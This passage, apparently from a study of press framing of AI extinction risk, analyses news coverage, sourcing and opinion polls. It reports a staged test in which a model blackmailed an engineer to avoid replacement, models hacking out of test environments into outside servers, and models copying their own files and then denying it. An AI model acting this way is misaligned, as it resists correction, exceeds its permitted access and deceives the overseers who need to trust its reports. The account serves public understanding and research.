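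On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not say how AI might cause extinction, so reporters had to find an explanation. The BBC took four scenarios from the Center: people might turn AI into a weapon, false information might destabilise society, power might become concentrated in a few hands, and people might grow helplessly dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. The first three are mostly about what people do with AI.

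The Center's website listed eight risks at the time. The BBC left out the four about the machine's own aims: systems that pursue a faulty measure of success, goals that emerge without anyone intending them, deception, and power-seeking. Readers of the BBC's list would have learned a lot about misuse but almost nothing about misalignment, a clear example of Entman's point about omissions.

But by then the word "alignment" had begun to appear. In April 2023 the *Financial Times* published a long article, "The dangerous race to God-like AI", which said researchers wanted such systems to have goals that "align" with human values. Its example was a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, that declined to explain methods of self-harm or to help users get bigoted language past Twitter's filters. Refusing harmful requests mainly protects people from misuse, so readers learned little from the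 example about systems that do damage while carrying out an innocent instruction, like the one at the parcel depot. Nerlich admits that when she began drafting her survey that June, she had never heard of alignment "apart from in the context of car tyres".

### Five articles and a rule about quotations

Horváthová searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Her keywords returned 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Coverage peaked in May 2023, and most articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. She analysed five in detail, from the *Daily Mail*, the *Independent*, the *Guardian*, the *Times* and Glasgow's *Herald*.

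Horváthová concludes that British coverage was alarmist, described AI as a person and relied on a few prominent men in technology. Five articles are too few to show that about the press as a whole, and she chose them to cover a range of views. The *Guardian* piece was an essay arguing that the apocalypse isn't coming. The *Times* piece, which Shadbolt co-wrote, argued that people were still in control, and the *Herald* mentioned the "existential threat" briefly before moving on to the Scottish economy. Horváthová also acknowledges that she opposed the focus on distant catastrophes before she began. She cites firmer evidence of alarm from Roe and Perkins, who placed 248 of 671 British headlines, or 37 per cent, under "impending danger".

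She also found that all five articles spent little space on how AI might cause extinction. This finding is more persuasive because it held even in articles with opposite opinions. The articles typically quoted somebody important on the risk and then changed the subject. MIRI had made much the same complaint in 2015.

The *Independent*'s report on the extinction statement shows how an explanation of an AI system's goals can become a description of its character. The report quoted a source who wanted AI systems to be "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Researchers use "aligned" to mean that a system's goals match those of the people in charge, which could be true of a thermostat. Loyalty is a trait of people and animals, so pairing the two words begins to make a misaligned system sound like a traitor.

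### Blackmail and a bestseller

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long safety document that described a test set at a fictional company. The researchers had the model act as an office assistant and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic explained that the researchers had deliberately left it little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, and that when it had more options it preferred milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email.

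TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Someone who read only that would picture real engineers and a real victim. The BBC's version, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", kept the condition and was closer to the document. Both fit the misalignment frame, and the reported behavior resembled Russell's prediction that a capable system would try to keep itself running to finish its task. But blackmail is a crime that people commit on purpose, often out of spite, and neither headline included the fact that the model had been given a goal to protect, so a reader could take either one as news that a machine had become malicious.

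Four months later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody can choose an AI system's goals, because companies train these systems rather than designing them piece by piece. A superintelligence with strange goals, they say, would kill everyone as a side effect, without hatred. The book was a bestseller, so it brought the misalignment frame to more general readers than any technical paper could. Its title conveys the outcome and the remedy, but only the text explains the cause.

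Reviewers engaged with the book's argument, and some thought it poor. Marcus (2026) reports in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that the *New York Times* compared the book to Scientology. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, had been kinder in the *Times Literary Supplement*, praising the book as a call to take the risks seriously but finding its account of how a machine would wipe out humanity unconvincing. The objection also applies to much of the news coverage. A misaligned goal can explain why a machine would do harm without explaining how the harm could reach everyone on Earth.

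### AI agents leave their test environments

Until 2026, reporters who wanted to illustrate misalignment had to use thought experiments, films or staged tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one still in internal testing. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), a report by the Associated Press (AP), covers these events.

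People who agreed on the facts gave very different explanations. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that models had hacked their way out of secure test environments "even though no one asked them to do this". Karl Bode, an American technology journalist, wrote that a company's automatic hacking software had done what it was programmed to do. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, blamed OpenAI. According to *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), she pointed out that the company had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the model was never out of control, because the staff could have stopped it at any time if they had been paying attention.

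Marks and Bode could both be right. The parcel-depot program cut late deliveries, as its engineers had set it to do, but in a way none of them had asked for. Mitchell's explanation fits too, since an override that the program could reach was also a security failure. But her account is about carelessness, which none of the four frames covers well. Nobody at OpenAI was using a model to harm Hugging Face, so it was not misuse. The misalignment frame comes closest because it also places responsibility on the engineers.

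### Does "rogue" mean malicious?

The most popular description of these incidents was that the AI had "gone rogue". Philip Ball, a science writer, objects that this makes the model sound like "some silicon serial killer". He also objects to how such language assigns blame. OpenAI commissioned an outside agency to report on the hack, and the agency wrote about AI "agents" with "workstreams", "coordinators" and "recruiters". Ball quotes Nerlich's complaint that nobody described the corporations similarly, as investigators bound by norms and ethics. Describing software as if it were staff may lead readers to overlook the company's responsibility.

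An AP story on ABC News told readers that an agent "goes rogue" when it takes action beyond the task somebody asked it to perform. That definition doesn't require a mind or malice, and the July disclosures met it. But it is slightly misleading about misalignment because it suggests disobedience, when a machine with a badly chosen goal may also cause harm by carrying out its task too faithfully.

Researchers who use words like "scheming" reply that they are describing behaviour, and that blander words would leave something out. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding one's real abilities and aims. In tests it published in December 2024, some models found a document saying that they would be replaced, and copied what they took to be their own files onto another server. Some of them denied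 it when asked. Saying only that the program "produced an incorrect output" would leave out what made the result worrying, that the copying and the denial served the same end. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended a version of this position for decades, arguing that it is reasonable to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals when doing so helps people predict what it will do, as chess players do with a computer opponent.

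Other researchers think the evidence has often been too thin to justify such wording. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared studies of AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which scientists who were fond of their animals read too much into striking anecdotes. They didn't dismiss the danger, but they wanted control conditions and a clear theory before anyone wrote that a model had "pretended" or "schemed".

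Both sides could settle many cases by asking what must be true for a verb to be accurate. "Escape" only requires something to get out of where people meant to keep it, as gas escapes from a pipe. "Scheme" requires concealment that serves a goal, which researchers can test for by changing the goal or the chance of getting caught and seeing whether the concealment changes. "Take revenge" requires resentment, which no test described here has shown. So a reporter can write that a model escaped or schemed without using the malice frame. But few news stories include Apollo's definition of scheming, and in ordinary English the word usually implies bad intent.

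### A resignation and a claim about awareness

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence that could improve itself, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the risk at more than 10 per cent within ten years and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The posts set off weeks of coverage.

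In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), Bode accused the press of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software "had gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody on the planet. If he was right, the press was still using the sentience frame in the autumn of 2026.

The reports don't support his claim. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, described the danger as a system smarter than people that might not obey its makers, and never mentioned consciousness. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems. Both used the misalignment frame, as did a short article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).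 The AP divided doomsday scenarios into a superintelligence controlling people (loss of control) and a rogue state or criminals using AI (misuse).

Several headlines gave no cause for the risk. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, summed up the background for Axios as a "scary, uncontrollable phase". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) led with the probability. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, emphasized the companies' rush. Celebrity news followed the same pattern in TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), whose summary said AI wasn't going to wipe out the world "yet".

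Comparisons to *Terminator* came closest to justifying Bode's complaint. The Information, a technology news site, ran the headline *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, although the warning, which was Hubinger's, was about unsolved alignment. Coxon had encouraged the comparison himself in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), saying that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from the film. Skynet, the film's AI, is self-aware, so viewers might well have assumed that Coxon was warning about self-aware AI, though he didn't mention awareness. The Pioneer reported that he had also asked researchers whether they would start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

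None of the headlines or summaries of these ten reports uses the words "aware", "conscious" or "sentient". A presenter or a tabloid may still have used them, since Bode's charge was about several weeks of news and this is a sample of only ten reports. But the outlet he names in making the charge, the *New York Times*, had by his own account described Coxon's resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything", which is a claim about Coxon.

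Bode's charge also grew as he repeated it. Ten days earlier, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) had said that Coxon believed software could soon gain human-level awareness. By 24 September, Bode was accusing the press of saying that it already had. He may have been continuing an older argument. *Your Software Is Not Sentient* (2026), published that May, had mocked the biologist Richard Dawkins for declaring Anthropic's chatbot conscious, and Bode seems to have taken later warnings about superintelligence as the same claim. In this small set of articles, the sentience frame came more clearly from Bode, a critic of the press, than from the press itself.

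### What the critics wanted instead

The critics had better grounds for complaining that the coverage explained too little. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hack. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. Ball also noticed that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at 10 per cent. Marcus wrote that Coxon had not spelled out his argument, and that journalists too rarely separated what he knew, such as the mood inside two companies, from what he was guessing. Linehan (2026), in the *Irish Times* column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage as a whole left readers uncomfortably short of answers.

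These critics accepted that AI was dangerous. Ball listed fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child abuse images. Bode expected bad actors to try to develop biological weapons or bring down a power grid, and thought automated hacking had become frighteningly fast. Both wanted journalists to give more space to the harm that people do with AI, and suspected that talk of extinction made the technology look more impressive than it was. In 2014 Russell had complained that commentators ignored the argument about goals. Twelve years later it was widely reported, though often reduced to a percentage.

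More than a year earlier, Joshua Rothman's *New Yorker* essay *Two Paths for A.I.* (2025) had contrasted two forecasts published that spring. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in protest, and his co-authors, imagined AI systems taking over AI research within a few years, until nobody could check the systems' goals. In one of its endings, the machines kill everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people could and should remain in control of it. Rothman was struck that well-informed people could hold such incompatible views of the same technology. He argued that whichever was right, the public could either stay passive or take charge.

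## Who supplies the explanations that journalists use?

Coxon and Hubinger were warning about companies that had employed them, and reporters on AI often rely on people with such ties. Researchers have counted how often journalists turn to the industry, but they did not record which explanation of the danger each source gave, so other evidence is needed to show who supplied the explanations.

### Who gets quoted

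In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the unique sources and universities 17 per cent. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. American newspapers also relied on business, which 64.7 per cent of the articles sampled by Chuan and colleagues cited as a source.

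In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) examined which academics appeared in the news. They used Google Scholar to find the 150 most cited AI specialists with academic email addresses in Britain and the same number in the United States, then searched for each name in coverage from September 1980 to September 2019 by 34 British and 80 American outlets.

| | Britain | United States |
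|---|---|---|
| Scholars with industry ties | 20 of 150 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Share of mentions that went to the ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Scholars whom the news never mentioned | 92 | 84 |

In the two countries together, the 16 per cent of scholars who had industry ties received 64.8 per cent of the mentions. How often other academics cited scholars made no detectable difference to their mentions. The causation could run either way, because companies were hiring well-known professors as well as promoting the ones they had. Brennen and colleagues counted names rather than quotations, so a story about a professor's new job would count as much as one quoting the professor's warning.

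Later counts using different methods found a similar dependence. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to call industry insiders "experts" and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics. One article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

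The media-monitoring firm Carma evaluated 12,000 articles from 37 markets for 2025. According to its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, chief executives made up 43 per cent of the top commentator groups. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI had 33 per cent of the coverage, Musk had 27 per cent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who talks about risk more than most, had 4 per cent.

However, industry sources mostly supplied good news. Carma classed 57 per cent of the coverage as positive, and Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Reliance on industry therefore explains the many product stories better than it explains the frightening ones.

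### Did journalists invent the conscious machine?

The Future of Life Institute's complaint about "conscious and/or evil" robots implies that reporters added consciousness to an argument that experts make without it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, give some reason to doubt this. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue" or uncontrollable AI. The search returned 233 publications, 188 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

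They report that "a considerable proportion" of the papers tied loss of control to mental states such as consciousness, awareness, sentience, autonomy or moral sentiment. In "The government of evil machines", Beltramini defines an intelligent machine as a sentient one. Saavedra-Rivano divides the future into the periods before and after AI becomes self-conscious. Arvan expects humanlike artificial moral agents to have consciousness and free will. Harvey predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality, which is close to the plot of *Terminator*. This is the only one of these examples that connects awareness with a motive.

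Bareis and colleagues give no count, and the proportion may be smaller than it sounds. They cite nine papers as examples, four of which they also cite as defining AI by what it can do. One of the four, by Leonard Dung, is about the risk that AI systems might suffer. Including "autonomy" widens the category further, since a drone or a misaligned scheduling program can be autonomous without being aware of anything.

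Bareis and colleagues' choice of papers also leaves out much of the technical literature on alignment, which researchers publish as preprints and conference papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a preprint that Amodei co-wrote before he helped to found Anthropic, explains how faulty objectives cause accidents. The search terms would probably also miss a paper on badly chosen goals that never mentioned extinction or catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because peer review and indexing should guarantee some rigour, and they concede that the databases don't cover every scientific view. They want less attention paid to extinction, so they had a reason to notice the weakest arguments for taking it seriously.

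Scholars put versions of the sentience frame into peer-reviewed publications, so reporters were not alone in using it. These publications don't show that reporters got it from scholars. Beltramini was writing in 2021, 37 years after the first *Terminator* film, and may have picked up the idea from popular culture like everybody else. The scientists whose warnings made the biggest headlines, such as Hawking, Russell and Hubinger, did not rely on the sentience frame.

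### Advocates with money

Writers disagree more sharply about why extinction stories spread. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, blames two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalists, who want to improve human reasoning, gathered around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out which charitable spending does the most good, and many of them decided that even a small chance of extinction deserved a great deal of money. Weiss-Blatt attributes the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI to three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. She says reporters rarely mention any of this when they quote a warning.

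Her best evidence of influence comes from within the movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that its ideas had clearly influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

Some of the money has also reached newsrooms through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which runs a fellowship for reporters. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, is among the center's backers, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Future of Life Institute as a funder in 2024. The fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that NBC News took on a fellow paid by a third party a month before it announced major layoffs.

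Showing that payments to fellows changed their articles would require comparing their stories with their colleagues'. The payments also can't explain coverage from before the Tarbell Center opened, such as the *Sunday Times* report in 2009, thirteen years earlier, that scientists feared "a revolt by killer robots". AI companies pay newsrooms as well. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) counted 19 news publishers and organisations with ties to OpenAI. Axios still ran the headline "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" in September 2026, but this may not show independence from OpenAI, because Anthropic is OpenAI's rival.

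The advocacy account also explains the misalignment frame much better than the others. In Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous machine, somebody tells an AI to make diamonds and it uses the atoms in human bodies to do so. The movement's organisations have campaigned for years against stories about spiteful robots. One headline, which Weiss-Blatt calls absurd, warned of "Evil Superhuman AI Robots". Advocates would have removed the word "evil" if they had controlled the wording.

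### Companies with something to sell

In the *Fortune* article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, offers a commercial explanation. He argues that AI is so expensive, and its business model so speculative, that its makers need investors and customers to believe it is immensely powerful, and that nothing could be more powerful than "an extinction-level technology."

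The timing is the best evidence for the view that AI companies' warnings are marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Anthropic's sale was weeks away and could value the company at $2 trillion, and that many people saw Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a blunder or "fear marketing". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) added that repeated warnings from executives hadn't hurt business.

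Serazio thinks that the risks can be real and that warnings about them help to sell the product, "intentional or not", so he isn't accusing anyone of lying. This makes his account more plausible but harder to test, because even an honest warning is consistent with it. There is little evidence on whether frightening people attracts customers or investors. Carma found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not won it substantially more favourable coverage than its competitors in 2025, though coverage is not the same as sales. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to have preferred to advertise AI as a way to get work done.

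Scott Alexander replies more bluntly in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Musk's remark about summoning the demon, for example, came more than a year before he helped to found OpenAI. Alexander also thinks that, as a corporate plot, the warnings would be "incredibly dumb". Weiss-Blatt names him as a leading rationalist, so he has a side in this argument. His point about dates is a strong argument against the idea that executives invented the danger to raise their share price. It is weaker against Serazio, because a belief that someone held without a financial motive in 2014 can still help to sell shares in 2026.

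### Researchers who mean it

The simplest explanation is that researchers say AI could kill everyone because they believe it. Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Coxon resigned about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, forfeiting them. It lists seven people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who gave such warnings within four days. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers often soften their language for the press "to sound sensible". If he is right, reporters had been hearing a milder version than colleagues heard in private, not an exaggerated one.

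Researchers outside AI companies are also concerned. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted higher priority for AI safety research. The question describes an outcome, so the answers don't show how many respondents were thinking of misaligned goals.

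Researchers who are sincerely alarmed can still be wrong, and other experts think they are. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts that question, and three said no. An editor chose the five, so their answers don't measure how opinion divides across the field, but they do show that a journalist could easily find informed dissent. Safety teams also attract people who were already worried, so alarm among Anthropic's alignment researchers partly reflects who applies for the job. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the scale of the risk.

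Sincerity also doesn't explain why some warnings spread more than others. Bostrom and Russell made careful arguments about goals in 2014, but Musk's remark about summoning a demon became better known than their arguments. The three accounts are compatible, since a researcher can believe a warning, a donor can pay to spread it and an investor can find it impressive, but all of them still need an editor to publish it.

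### What newsrooms reward

Editors have commercial reasons to publish such warnings, and Weiss-Blatt collected several examples of their popularity. Microsoft's chief technology officer called Roose's column about Sydney one of the most-read stories in the history of the *New York Times*. Ian Hogarth said his "God-like AI" article was the most read on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* wrote, in a tweet he later deleted, that his article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Rose's example is the most useful because it compares a pessimistic article with an optimistic one. The others are successes that people were happy to mention, and nobody has compiled a list of apocalyptic articles that attracted few readers.

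Other pressures favour company press releases. Several British technology journalists who worked for tabloids or online outlets told Brennen and colleagues that they had to meet regular traffic targets. Some said they often wrote stories from press releases, while others strongly denied it. Product news takes little work to produce and stories about extinction attract readers, which may be why business stories dominate counts of AI coverage while people remember the stories about killer robots.

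Some of the journalists also admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, which one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". Brennen and colleagues think this helps explain why the same few names keep appearing. It could also explain why articles leave out causes, because a reporter who copies a striking sentence from another article seldom copies the paragraph that explains it.

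Benj Edwards, who covers AI for the technology site Ars Technica, told Weiss-Blatt that people are primed to expect an AI takeover because everyone has grown up with films and television about one. Reporters have seen the same films, and so have readers, who must imagine a cause themselves when an article gives only a probability.

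## What do the public think makes AI dangerous?

Pollsters, like headline writers, tend to focus on the size of the danger and leave out its cause. There are plenty of figures on how many people expect AI to destroy humanity, but much less evidence on how those people think it would happen.

### How many people expect the worst

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults, between 23 and 27 October 2025, how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". Sixty-three per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". Fifty-three per cent thought the same of "AI will destroy humanity", including 20 per cent who thought it very likely.

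Other answers in the same poll suggest that many people held these views loosely. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Since 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, at least 24 per cent must have thought both likely. Only 47 per cent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than expected it to destroy humanity. People could answer "not sure" or "equally positive and negative" to that question, whereas they seem to have had to choose a side on each prediction.

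The phrase "at some point in the future" also makes it easy to agree. When Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, set time limits in 2023, an estimated 9 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. Only 4 per cent named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, against 42 per cent for nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and 55 per cent included nuclear war, which was still well ahead of climate change and pandemics.

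In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The same year, 47.9 per cent of respondents to the AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. Some people held this fear before ChatGPT was released. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 36 per cent of the British public saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival.

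| Source | Country and year | What people were responding to | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robohub | Britain, 2016 | AI threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36% |
| Rethink Priorities | US, 2023 | Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| YouGov | US, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Anthis and colleagues | US, 2023 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% |
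| Yahoo/YouGov | US, 2025 | AI will destroy humanity at some point | 53% |

The rows can't show a trend because each uses a different question. A rise from 46 to 53 per cent could reflect growing fear or just the change in wording from "concerned" to "likely".

Polls that repeated a question give firmer evidence of change, though they concern everyday harm. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent. Both increases came before AI models broke out of their test environments that July and Coxon resigned in September, so neither event can explain them.

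### What worries people when they can choose

Most people who explain their distrust of AI in their own words cite problems other than the end of the world. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports a poll of more than 10,000 Americans, conducted from April to August 2025, in which two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were that it produces false information, that bad actors can use it, and that there is too little control and regulation of it. Pew Research Center asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. The most common answer, given by 27 per cent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, which could happen even if AI were not conscious, hostile or misaligned and no criminals used it.

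*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, reports a study in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025. The sample was not representative. The three highest-rated concerns were false information, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, all of which involve people using AI against other people. Job losses came fourth, autonomous weapons sixth, giving up more and more control to AI seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. The order in the middle of the list is uncertain because many of the averages were close together, but the top three were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve.

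People who worried about one item also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between pairs of the 16 concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Someone who answers "very concerned" to a question about extinction may therefore be expressing some general unease about AI, including unease about scams and jobs, without having a particular catastrophe in mind.

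The Future of Life Institute got a very different ranking when it asked Americans to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI. The reasons with the most support concerned extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute campaigns for limits on such systems, and asking about *advanced* AI probably made people think of powerful future machines rather than today's chatbots. But in a test of messages on 1,063 people, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising the public in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best.

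### Four explanations, no matching options

None of these surveys offers consciousness, hostility, wrong goals and misuse as separate answers. Misuse is the easiest of the four to find in them, as it was in the counts of newspaper articles.

Some years before ChatGPT, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal came close to testing the other explanations in *Scary Robots*. They surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and showed those who had heard of AI eight short statements, four hopeful and four fearful. One was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Forty-four per cent had heard the idea in the media or in conversation, 45 per cent were concerned by it, and 30 per cent thought it likely to come true, against 16 per cent who thought it unlikely. The researchers named this statement "Uprising", which suggests malice, but respondents saw only the sentence itself. They could have had in mind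 a malicious AI, a misaligned one or just a program that beats people at a task such as chess.

Cave and colleagues classed their survey's statement on weapons as a hope, because it said that AI might strengthen "our" military power. Yet 34 per cent of respondents were concerned by it and only 17 per cent were excited. Some may have been thinking of what their own government would do with such weapons, and others of weapons that people could not control.

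The question closest to misalignment in any of these polls is about science. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7 per cent expected valuable ones. Unintended outcomes would include the parcel-depot accident, but also a drug's unexpected side effect or a program's arithmetical mistakes.

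| Survey | Sentience | Malice | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | Only as suffering by the AI itself | No option | Only in a long description of superintelligence | Scams, false information, authoritarian control |
| Cave and colleagues | No option | "More powerful than us", with no motive | Same statement, with no goal | Military weapons, loosely |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | No option | No option | Harmful unintended outcomes, loosely | No direct option |
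| Civiqs, in people's own words | Not a main reason | Not a main reason | Too little control, loosely | Use by bad actors |

For the superintelligence entry in the first row, about half of the Clearer Thinking participants read a description in which an inventor tells a superintelligence to make as much money as possible. The machine then has a reason to seize every resource on the planet and prevent anyone from stopping it, which is almost exactly Russell's argument. The other half read only that such an AI might gain power and use it in harmful ways. Superintelligence could therefore rank thirteenth among people who had read about misalignment and people who had not, so its rank doesn't show which cause they had in mind.

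A pollster could ask people directly: "Suppose that an AI system killed a large number of people. Which would be the most likely reason?" The options would be that it had become conscious, that it hated people, that it was pursuing a goal its makers had not intended, or that somebody had used it to kill, along with "don't know". The poll would need to allow several answers, since a person might believe that AI would become conscious and then turn hostile. People who had never thought about the cause might still pick whichever option sounded familiar.

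### "It will only do as programed"

There is better evidence on the reasoning of people who are not worried. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines responses to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In an earlier poll, 59 per cent of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26 per cent had disagreed. The researchers then recruited 1,101 other Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked whether each person agreed with the statement and why, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

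| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reasons don't depend on any theory of how AI would do harm. Many people thought that nuclear war or climate change was a worse threat than AI, but they might still have supported rules for AI.

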